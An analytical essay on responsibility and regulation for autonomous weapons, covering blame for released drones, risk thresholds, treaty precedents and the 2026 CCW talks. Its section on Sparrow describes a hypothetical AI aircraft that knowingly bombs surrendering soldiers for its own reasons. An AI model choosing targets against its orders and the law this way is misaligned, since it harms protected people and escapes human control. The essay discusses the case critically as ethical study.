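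People can still catch a shared mistake at the last moment. Scharre recounts an American attack in Serbia in April 1999, when headquarters gave a crew the coordinates of a suspected radar. The crew were guiding the weapon by its camera, and as it approached they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact they steered it into an empty field. If a thousand crews had been given bad coordinates, each would have had some chance of doing the same, so some would probably have succeeded, though not all.

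Human failures also tend to be slower. Panic has to spread from one soldier to the next, and bad doctrine does its harm over months, whereas copies of a program can fail at the same moment without any contact. But the slower pace helps only if someone uses the time to correct the mistake. The use of body counts in Vietnam continued for years, while engineers might fix a faulty program within days, so a human army's shared mistakes could kill more people in the end.

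A shared software fault can also cause harm without an autonomous weapon. If the reports about the Israeli target lists are accurate, one badly chosen characteristic could have put thousands of the wrong people on them, and a reviewer with 20 seconds for each name would have had little chance of noticing.

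## Who is responsible when a released weapon's consequences cannot be controlled

Suppose an officer releases 1,000 drones to destroy army trucks on a stretch of road, and an unnoticed software fault causes 40 of them to attack buses full of refugees. The officer did not want the deaths or choose the buses, and could not call the drones back. People might naturally conclude that nobody is to blame, because nobody could control what happened, or that the officer is to blame for releasing weapons that nobody could control.

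### What the officer knew

An officer who gives this order never knows which trucks the drones will hit. Not knowing how many people they will kill is a separate matter, and so is not knowing what kind of harm may follow, such as an attack on a hospital, a fire that spreads to a village or a war with a neighbouring country. A single drone with a small warhead, sent over a road that only the army uses, will kill soldiers the officer can't name, but it won't kill a thousand people.

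Releasing a weapon is reckless only if there is uncertainty about the number or kind of harms it will cause, and uncertainty about which target it will hit is not enough. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) describes autonomous weapons as unpredictable partly because nobody can say when or where a tank-hunting weapon will attack, or which tank it will hit. It later argues that releasing such an unpredictable weapon is reckless in most places. But not knowing which tank the weapon will hit is no reason to expect it to hit anything other than tanks. Some of the paper's examples do involve uncertainty about the number or kind of harms, such as an autonomous submarine that mistakes a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel.

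Blame also depends on what the officer had in mind. An officer who wants the refugees dead intends the harm. One who wants only to destroy the trucks, but is sure that some buses will burn too, foresees the harm without intending it. An officer who knowingly takes a serious risk of hitting the buses, without a good enough reason, is reckless. One who never thinks about the buses, although any careful officer would have, is negligent. If even a careful officer could not have known of the danger, the officer is not to blame, though somebody else may be.

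### Programmer, commander and machine

The best-known argument that nobody would be to blame comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. The machine knows that they want to surrender and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that here we would have nobody to charge:

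1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
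3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the machine really chose its own target and its orders did not determine the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because we can only hold something responsible if we could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow bases the requirement that someone be responsible mainly on respect. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who it was and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify anyone responsible. He accepts that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, but objects to any weapon that typically causes such deaths.

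Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages or destroying it, but doubts that either would count as punishment unless the robot's suffering could move us as a person's does. If it could, the robot would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

Sparrow's claim about the commanding officer is the most doubtful. He concedes that if "autonomy" means only that a weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, releasing it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer remains responsible for what it hits. He also says the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new ethical questions. His argument concerns later machines that act on something like beliefs and desires of their own. He compares them to child soldiers, who make real decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be blamed for them.

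This argument therefore doesn't apply to the drones that attacked the buses, if they only compare camera images with a description. The comparison with child soldiers may not support the argument either. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around northern Uganda. They have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings by those children. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, even if that person is nearly competent. The same seems true of giving a weapon to a machine whose judgement one has no good reason to trust. Robillard also holds people responsible, as long as the weapon isn't a genuine agent.

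Leveringhaus questions whether someone must be responsible for a killing for it to be just. On one common view, permissibility depends on whether the victim was a lawful target, so killing an enemy combatant can be permissible even if nobody can answer for it. That may be right about an armed soldier on a road, but it doesn't justify killing surrendering troops or refugees, whom nobody may attack.

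### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but argues that the commander has it. Under his demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur in any of them without that order.

By this definition, an officer who sends a drone on patrol does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, since in slightly different conditions it would have bombed another truck or none. But the officer does control whether the drone goes out to attack, and therefore whether it puts anybody at risk. Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two people at his mercy and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he did not control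 which one died.

Unlike the officer, who doesn't want to hit refugees, the killer wants somebody to die. Himmelreich's other example therefore involves good intentions. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision, which means explaining it and perhaps apologising to the families, but deserves blame only if the decision was reckless or negligent.

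Sparrow's argument loses much of its force if the duty to answer is separated from blame, because families can then get an explanation even when nobody deserves punishment. That explanation may still be less than they want. Himmelreich holds that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing of these particular people, so a widow who asks why her husband died will be told only why an officer thought the risk was worth taking.

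Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of what the officer controlled and must answer for. An officer controls whether a drone goes out both when the chance that it will kill refugees is one in two and when it is one in a billion. Himmelreich does say that officers need to find out more when more is at stake, and that anybody can foresee that some weapons will make mistakes.

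### Mines, germs and fire

People released things they couldn't control long before they had autonomous weapons.

| What someone releases | Whom will it harm? | How many? | What kind of harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mines on a path | Unknown | Unknown, but the number of mines sets a rough limit | Known |
| A contagious pathogen | Unknown | Unknown, with no clear limit | Partly known, since pathogens can mutate |
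| A fire in dry country | Unknown | Unknown, and dependent on the wind | Partly known |
| Armed drones over a road | Unknown | Unknown, but the number of warheads sets a rough limit | Known if the software works |

A soldier who buries mines on a path that villagers use, and leaves no map or warning, doesn't know who will step on them. If a child steps on one ten years later, the soldier can't excuse himself by saying he had no control over who it would be, because that lack of control is a large part of the complaint against him. He did control where he put the mines and whether he marked them.

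Sparrow says that when an army uses anti-personnel mines or weapons of mass destruction, nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who dies, and that this is partly why such weapons are immoral. That describes the mine-layer's attitude well, but he can be responsible without taking responsibility. We can blame him for not caring who dies only if we think he is responsible for burying the mines.

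The pathogen is closer to Sparrow's learning machine, because it can change in ways its maker never predicted. Someone who releases it in an enemy barracks may expect it to stay there. If it mutates and kills people in the next city, few of us would accept the unpredictability of the mutation as an excuse, because the danger that the pathogen might spread or change was a strong reason not to release it.

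Lack of control is a ground for blame only if the possible harm is serious and the person knew, or should have known, about it. If someone burns rubbish on a hot, windy day in dry country and the fire reaches a neighbour's house, we blame them for lighting it in those conditions, even if they meant no harm and thought an accident unlikely. The same fire would have been harmless after a week of rain, although they could not have controlled the sparks then either.

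In all three cases, an ordinary adult could see the danger. Someone who lights a fire after the fire service has inspected and approved the site is much less to blame. Officers who release autonomous weapons may often be in that position.

### Approved weapons and fair risks

Simpson and Müller think we should assign blame for a weapon's failures the way we do for a bridge's. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the concrete had too much sand, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it is washed away by rain expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system ought to be.

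For autonomous weapons, public authorities would set this level, engineers would build to it, and officers would use the weapons only in the conditions for which it was set. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by their failure to do their part. If they all did their jobs and a drone still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore accept a gap in blame rather than in responsibility. They compare the weapon's owners to a company whose malaria drug makes a few patients hallucinate. The company can be justified in selling the drug and still owe those patients compensation.

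For them, the crucial question is whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it. Let r₁ be the risk to the enemy's civilians of unjust death in a war fought only by people, and r₂ their risk if the other side also uses autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

- r₂ must be lower than r₁.
- r₂ must be as low as technology can feasibly make it.

Simpson and Müller argue that an unequal reduction in risk can be acceptable if everyone's risk falls and no available alternative would share the reduction more equally. They are answering the objection that sending machines to fight seems unfair, because it spares an army's own soldiers but leaves the enemy's civilians with some risk. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers have no complaint if they are now less likely to drown.

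I find this the most useful of the replies to Sparrow, but r₂ depends on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy. Suppose 100,000 civilians live in a war zone. A human army carries out 1,000 attacks, each with a 2% chance of killing one civilian, so about 20 die and each person's risk is one in 5,000. The army then switches to drones, which halve that chance to 1% but are so cheap that it carries out 10,000 attacks. About 100 civilians die, and each person's risk rises to one in 1,000, so the drones fail the first condition even though they are more accurate. Testing a single drone could not reveal this, because the risk also depends on how many drones the army uses.

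The comparison also assumes that the war would have happened anyway. If a government started it only because drones made it easier to start, the civilians would have faced no risk from that war without them. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that easier resort to war and the concentration of power are serious objections that their conditions don't answer.

Some failures are hard to judge one at a time. If a drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is below standard. An army likewise needs a record of many flights to judge a drone, and if it releases 10,000 drones at once, it may not have most of that record until after the harm is done.

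### Blame divided among many people

An officer who releases drones can blame several others for the consequences, whereas a mine-layer had nobody else to blame. The officer relies on a laboratory's certificate. The laboratory tests the drone in conditions that the defence ministry specifies, the ministry bases those conditions on information from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer warns in its manual that the drone might make mistakes.

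The people who developed a weapon may each have acted reasonably. Suppose development has five independent stages, and the person in charge of each accepts a 1% chance of adding a serious fault. The finished weapon then has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such fault. Each person might honestly say that 1% was acceptable, although 5% was not. If nobody had the job of adding up the risks, the people most clearly at fault are those who set up the system without giving anyone that job.

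Each person who contributes to a harm can be fully to blame for it. Two people who plan and commit a murder together, for example, are both guilty of murder. The involvement of others reduces a person's blame only to the extent that the person has good reason to believe those others have dealt with the danger. An officer who has seen the drones attack the wrong vehicles in exercises no longer has that reason, even if the drones have been certified. The Patriot missile system's mistakes in training gave American commanders this kind of warning.

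Trust in a weapon can make people careless. Leveringhaus mentions the hypothesis that armies use precision weapons over crowded cities, where accidents are bound to happen, because they think the weapons are precise. Requiring a person to approve each attack wouldn't necessarily make it clearer who is to blame. Sparrow points out that a pilot may rely on a computer to distinguish friends from enemies, and it is uncertain how far we can blame the pilot if the computer is wrong.

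### Accepting responsibility in advance

*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) explains Taddeo and Blanchard's view that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if the people who design, develop and deploy it first accept responsibility, knowingly and willingly, for whatever it does, including what nobody could have predicted. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". To make the gambit fair, they want systems that people can understand, well-informed decision-makers, regular audits and a procedure for putting mistakes right.

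The proposal would allow the gambit only for weapons not intended to be lethal, such as ones that disable equipment, because using it with lethal weapons would mean gambling with other people's lives. So it isn't a defence of the drones that attacked the buses.

Even for other weapons, having an officer accept responsibility in advance seems to change less than one might hope. An officer who releases a weapon recklessly is to blame with or without a signature. If the officer took every reasonable precaution, signing doesn't make bad luck the officer's fault, and it may give the army a scapegoat. Signing is probably most useful for settling beforehand who will have to explain what happened, and for making that person ask harder questions before the release.

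Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce such a commitment. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first called the strike necessary, then a tragic mistake, but punished nobody. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's finding that the American military justice system relies largely on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders decide which cases go to trial, even when their own judgement may be in question.

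People carried out the Kabul strike, and the military could identify them. If some of them were reckless or negligent, the problem was a failure to hold them to account, which can happen without autonomous weapons. Autonomy could still make the problem worse, since an army reluctant to punish its officers could also blame the software.

### One order and ten thousand deaths

An officer who murders ten thousand people with a single order wrongs each victim separately and must answer to every family, even though the officer made only one decision. However, someone who kills ten thousand people one at a time ignores ten thousand opportunities to stop. So the number of wrongs grows with the number of victims, but how badly the killings reflect on the killer may not grow at the same rate.

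Reckless releases are harder to judge. Suppose two officers each release 10,000 drones, knowing there is a 1% chance of a fault that would kill 10,000 civilians, and the fault occurs in only one release. If we judge the officers by the risk they took, they are equally to blame, since each release carried an expected 100 deaths, but if we judge them by results, one is responsible for 10,000 deaths and the other for none.

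Himmelreich's account favours judging the officers by the risk they took, although most people would probably feel very differently about the two. Judging by risk also has a practical advantage. If such a fault appears in only one release in a hundred, an army that investigates only massacres will fail to investigate 99 of every 100 equally reckless officers.

The amount of possible harm also affects how sure the officer has to be. Let H be the number of civilians a fault would kill, p the probability of the fault, and B the largest expected number of civilian deaths that the military gain could justify. The release is acceptable only if pH is no greater than B, so:

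p ≤ B/H

If ten times as many drones bring ten times the military gain, B and H both grow tenfold and p can stay the same. But if the extra drones add danger without much gain, p has to fall. In the next table, the gain is assumed to justify one expected civilian death, whatever the size of the release. The last column shows how many independent trials without a failure the army would need to be 95% confident that p is low enough.

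| Civilians a fault could kill | Highest acceptable probability of the fault | Trials without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

These trials would also have to cover the conditions that might bring out a fault, so no army could realistically do enough of them for the largest releases. It could instead reduce H, for example by giving the drones less fuel or keeping them away from towns. An officer who can't show that p is low, and has done nothing to limit H, is responsible in much the same way as someone who lights a fire in a dry wind.

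A large release also makes proportionality harder to judge, because judging all the attacks together can permit strikes that separate reviews would have stopped. Suppose drones destroy 10,000 army trucks, 9,990 on empty roads and ten beside market stalls, where each explosion kills 20 civilians. The operation kills 200 civilians, or one for every 50 trucks, and an officer might reasonably think it proportionate as a whole. But anyone who reviewed the ten attacks beside the stalls would probably have refused to kill 20 civilians for one truck.

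Article 51 of Additional Protocol I partly limits this kind of averaging by forbidding bombardments that treat clearly separate military targets in a town as one. The officer could also tell the drones not to attack when civilians are close by, which would spare the people at the market but would also protect a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city. One person can judge proportionality for many attacks only to the extent that the attacks are alike in relevant ways or that the officer has foreseen their differences.

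### The law on effects that nobody can limit

Article 51 bans attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. This ban is the closest legal counterpart to blaming someone for a fire in dry country. According to the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, it is also customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol. The ICRC acknowledges that the wording "begs the question" of what the required limits are. In practice, the rule concerns weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space and are likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. The ICRC's example, taken from a US Air Force manual, is biological weapons, whose effects escape an army's control even if it aims them at a military target.

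A drone doesn't seem to fall under this ban just because nobody knows which truck it will hit. If it can fly for only an hour within a fixed area, its effects are limited in time and space, although using it may still be unlawful if it can't tell trucks from buses. A weapon that stays armed for months and that nobody can recall is much more like the mine and the pathogen. Leveringhaus worries about an autonomous submarine that is still hunting on the high seas after the war ends.

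An officer can break the rule without committing a crime. Article 85 of the Protocol makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker launches it wilfully, knowing it will cause excessive harm to civilians. In the Galić case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not through mere negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have held that awareness of a mere risk is not enough. An officer who believed there was a 1% chance of a massacre was aware only of a risk.

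Recklessness is also hard to prove. The videos from Kherson helped to prove the pilots' intent, but a video from an autonomous drone doesn't show what the officer knew before releasing it. Prosecutors would need test reports, software settings and internal messages, most of which the army or the manufacturer would hold.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so it can't be the subordinate whose crime the doctrine requires. The doctrine could apply to a general who learns that junior officers are releasing drones unlawfully and lets them continue, but only if their conduct is itself a crime.

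*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by the technology-ethics think tank IEET, notes that the law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others, and recommends legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of the doctrines that might apply. For example, an adult who gets a small child to steal is guilty of the theft. The adult meant the theft to happen, so this rule would help assign responsibility to an officer who used drones to murder civilians, but much less to one who merely took a bad risk.

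States can pay compensation even when no commander is guilty. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan and went on a shooting rampage against civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command. Sparrow thinks we owe families a person who accepts responsibility for the death, and a payment doesn't provide that. But compensation doesn't depend on proving what an officer knew, and it can increase with the number of victims, while a prison sentence can't exceed the officer's lifetime.

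## Rules that limit numbers and rules that limit autonomy

Punishment and compensation come after people have died, but states can also agree in advance to forbid a weapon or limit its use. Which rule makes sense depends on what is wrong with autonomous weapons. If it is wrong in itself for a machine to select human targets, the rule should forbid that however few weapons are used. If the problem is scale, the rule should limit how many weapons an army releases, how small they are or how large an area they cover. People who accept neither objection can ask states to enforce the existing law of war.

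The next table applies a simple version of each rule to five attacks. The cap permits up to 1,000 weapons per attack, and "allowed" means only that that rule doesn't forbid the attack.

| Attack | Ban on machine selection of people | Cap on numbers | Existing law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One autonomous drone sent against enemy soldiers | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the drone is accurate enough |
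| 10,000 autonomous drones sent against enemy soldiers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the drones are accurate enough |
| 10,000 autonomous drones sent against unstaffed radars | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 10,000 drones, each sent to kill a civilian on a list of names | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One large bomb dropped on a city to kill its people | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

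The ban does not cover the attack on the named civilians, because people chose the victims and the drones only had to find them. The cap prohibits an attack on radars even though it would kill nobody. Existing law forbids both massacres, but it mostly governs what people do with weapons, so a government planning a massacre may lawfully own the drones until it uses them. That is a serious weakness if the main worry is people who would break the law anyway.

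### Fewer than ten submunitions

The clearest rule about numbers is an exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over an area. A single attack may release hundreds or many thousands of them, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed in Dublin forbids member states to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Under Article 2, however, a munition does not count as a cluster munition if it meets all of these conditions:

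- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each has a design that lets it detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out.

The American CBU-97 fails the first condition because it releases 40 warheads that search for vehicles. It would still be one over the limit if we counted only the ten canisters that carry them. An artillery shell with two heavier warheads of the same sort could pass.

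Under the third condition, a submunition can qualify for the exemption only if it finds its own target, so machine selection counts in a weapon's favour. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that states already regard machine selection as wrong in itself. It is less of a problem for someone who objects only when the target is a person, because the exempt weapons search for vehicles.

The threshold of ten also applies to each munition rather than to the whole attack. An army that fires 1,112 shells with nine submunitions each releases 10,008 submunitions without breaking the rule. The treaty's stated reasons are to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the danger from unexploded submunitions, and neither concerns how few people can carry out the attack. The rule is therefore a weak precedent for capping the size of a swarm, though it does show that states can agree on an exact figure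 even when nothing morally important changes between nine and ten.

A missile that releases fifty armed two-kilogram drones seems to fit the definition of a cluster munition, which covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. If soldiers launch the same drones from the back of a truck, the definition probably doesn't apply, because a truck is not a munition.

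### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines forbids its members to lay even one, and they may keep only a few for training in detection and clearance. It covers mines that explode because a person touches or comes near them, but not mines for use against vehicles or mines that a soldier watches and sets off by hand. The legality of the same explosive can therefore depend on whether a soldier decides when it goes off or the victim triggers it by stepping on it.

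The treaty's ban on mines is very close to a ban on autonomy. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and says that states first tried restrictions and precautions before prohibiting them entirely. But it attributes the prohibition to the mines' indiscriminate effects, which a better sensor might reduce. The treaty would still forbid a mine that could recognise children and spare them, so the rule fits the view that machine selection is wrong in itself better than the reasons given for the rule do.

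A limit of zero weapons is simple, but states can still abandon it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

### A minimum size

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. Russell, who took part, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that one idea was for states to ban autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would rule out small drones that hunt people but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none of them would have to fear that a rival had secretly gained a decisive lead in these larger weapons.

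The model is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia had invented a bullet designed to explode inside its victim, and Russian diplomats saw that it could start an arms race. The states they called together agreed to give up exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell says this ban still holds, at least approximately.

A minimum weight limits scale indirectly. A truck that carries ten tonnes can hold 100,000 drones of 100 grams but 2,000 drones of five kilograms. If preparing a drone also takes work in proportion to its weight, one worker can prepare only a fiftieth as many, and the ceiling of 500 deaths per participant in the earlier invented example falls to 10. The real fall would be smaller, since a heavier drone can carry a warhead that kills several people.

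The effect of a minimum weight depends largely on the figure chosen. The Turkish Kargu, a drone about the size of a dinner plate, carries three pounds of explosive, so it would easily exceed a 400-gram minimum. A large autonomous aircraft that fires a hundred small missiles would be allowed under any minimum unless the rule also covered the missiles it carries.

Russell calls such an agreement better than nothing but far from ideal. It would accept in practice that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pushing against the limit, and a black market would probably emerge. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. For example, armies may not use irritant chemicals in war even though many countries let their police use them.

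These reasons mostly concern stability. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a single autonomous drone could therefore still support a total ban, expecting states to uphold it more reliably than a five-kilogram limit. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that states may not uphold a total ban for long when they feel threatened.

### The biological weapons precedent

Russell argues that the United States and Britain have already accepted his main argument in the case of biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them for the sake of American security, and Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. On this view, to accept it for autonomous weapons too, the two countries only have to see that these weapons would shift power from strong states to weak ones and to armed groups, even if they don't think the weapons are immoral.

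But the American military could do without the biological weapons Nixon gave up, because it had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to control on a battlefield. Armies now depend on small drones every day. One country's restraint would also achieve less, because many others already make armed drones.

The convention also has no regular inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. So the precedent supports the claim that self-interest can lead a powerful state to renounce a weapon, but gives little reassurance about states that cheat.

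### The Red Cross position and the diplomats' draft

In the position it adopted on 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area the weapons operate, and on the scale of their use. It also recommended that they be used only where there are no civilians, and only under the supervision of a person who can step in and switch them off.

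The ban on targeting people applies to a single drone as much as to ten thousand, as it should if machine selection of people is wrong in itself. The ICRC wants to limit scale partly so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack, which is not the reason Russell would give. Its 2026 paper explains why scale affects that judgement. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon has to be sure beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. That may be possible for one drone over an empty road for ten minutes, but nobody could think through all the possible strikes by 1,000 drones over a province for a day.

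Much of this would change little for armies at first. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under supervision. The organisation worries that armies are relaxing these practices. It also points out that some of the most effective bans, such as the St Petersburg Declaration and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, preceded wide use of the weapons.

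However, the proposed bans probably wouldn't cover drones that hunt 10,000 people from a list of names, or the reported Israeli system for drawing up such lists. The 2026 paper doesn't treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that people have already defined, and it sets aside software that only helps people to decide.

The draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS dated 18 December 2025 is weaker. It does not ban targeting people outright. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires, which largely repeats the existing rule in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I. On scale, it only recommends that states restrict the operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements" that the weapons can undertake autonomously. It also recommends that states keep the weapons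 within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects. Read literally, the limit to military objects would spare soldiers, but it is only a recommendation, and its stated aim is to protect civilians.

The draft gives no figure for the number of engagements, so each state would choose its own. Its restrictions on making and stockpiling apply only to weapons that armies cannot use lawfully, so a state could build a million accurate drones without violating it.

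The group changed the text again before adopting it on 4 September 2026. In a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair says the final version still requires human control and judgement. Austria complains in the same transcript that the group deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also expresses disappointment, but considers the text enough to start negotiating a treaty.

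### Enforcing existing law

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with the law of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

There is a reasonable case for this view. Using a swarm to murder civilians is already a crime, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, ranks strengthening these reviews as the easiest way to improve compliance. Conroy adds that some of the most shocking recent harms involving AI were planned in detail by people, and that the software did exactly as they asked. A ban on autonomy would not have prevented those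 harms.

Reviews are less useful against scale. They assess whether a type of weapon can be lawful, so a drone might pass whether the army means to buy a hundred or a million. Reviews also need to cover some things that are very hard to test. Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that laboratories can check how well software tells one object from another, although researchers have caused such software to misidentify a plastic turtle as a rifle. He could not see how anyone would test for proportionality, because it depends so much on the wider military situation.

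Russell also asked the committee why Britain opposed a binding ban on weapons it said it would never use. A state that gives up a weapon but opposes a treaty banning it leaves its enemies free to build the weapon.

Rules are hardest to enforce against the people the scale argument is about. In 2025 UN investigators found that the drone attacks around Kherson were crimes against humanity, yet short-range drones killed more civilians in Ukraine in the first half of 2026 than in the first three years of the war.

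### What states agreed in Geneva

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair its committee on autonomous weapons, proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October.

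The conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. It left open whether the rules will be legally binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) stresses that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The experts still have to decide whether to forbid machines from targeting people and whether the rules should include any figure for scale.

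The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block a strict rule. Its members negotiated over cluster munitions for nearly seven weeks in 2008 and failed to agree, while other states wrote the Convention on Cluster Munitions separately. Russell expected states to take autonomous weapons outside the CCW too, either to a separate treaty process or to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote. Leaving the CCW would make a strict ban easier to write, but the states with the most weapons might not join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties.

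### What inspectors could check

When the Kargu drone appeared in 2017, its manufacturer advertised that it could attack human targets autonomously, using face recognition. In May 2023 the Turkish ambassador told the CCW that the drone had never been autonomous and that nobody had claimed it was, but Russell had kept copies of the advertisements. Diplomats can argue for years about what one well-known drone does, so inspectors will have trouble determining what a warehouse full of drones can do when their owners can replace the software overnight.

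Russell told the Lords committee that trying to contain such software is "probably futile" and that a ban should cover the physical weapons. Mass production is hard to hide, and he doubts that the Islamic State group could have set up a factory making millions of drones. The group could convert small numbers of civilian drones, but then it might as well use human pilots. States could also monitor the trade in civilian parts, as they monitor the chemical industry.

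That leaves factories that openly make piloted drones. Russell suggested two ways to stop an army from turning these into autonomous weapons:

- The drone's computer would have no physical connection to the circuit that fires its weapon, so that new software could not pull the trigger.
- The number of piloted weapons would have to correspond to the number of piloting stations.

Physical separation could work for a drone that drops grenades or launches missiles. It would be much less effective for a drone that explodes on impact, because the software only has to steer it into someone.

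Matching drones to piloting stations comes closer than any other rule here to limiting deaths per participant, because it ties the number of weapons to the number of people who can use them. But armies use up drones quickly and need many for each pilot; Hammes's figures for Ukraine come to 20 per pilot. An inspector could not distinguish a few weeks' supply for those pilots from a stockpile that two people with new software could launch at once.

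A cap on the number of drones applies regardless of their software, but a country with large factories could exceed it quickly. A country that makes 1.5 million drones a year can build another 10,000 in two and a half days. An army could also evade the cap by dividing its drones into ten groups of 1,000 and calling each a separate attack. Verbruggen (2021) points out in *Drone swarms* that most arms control treaties regulate individual weapons, whereas the harm from a swarm comes from the group.

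It may be unclear what counts as one weapon. The definition the CCW group adopted in September covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack it, and that these roles can change from moment to moment. Inspectors would then struggle to tell one system with a thousand parts from a thousand separate systems.

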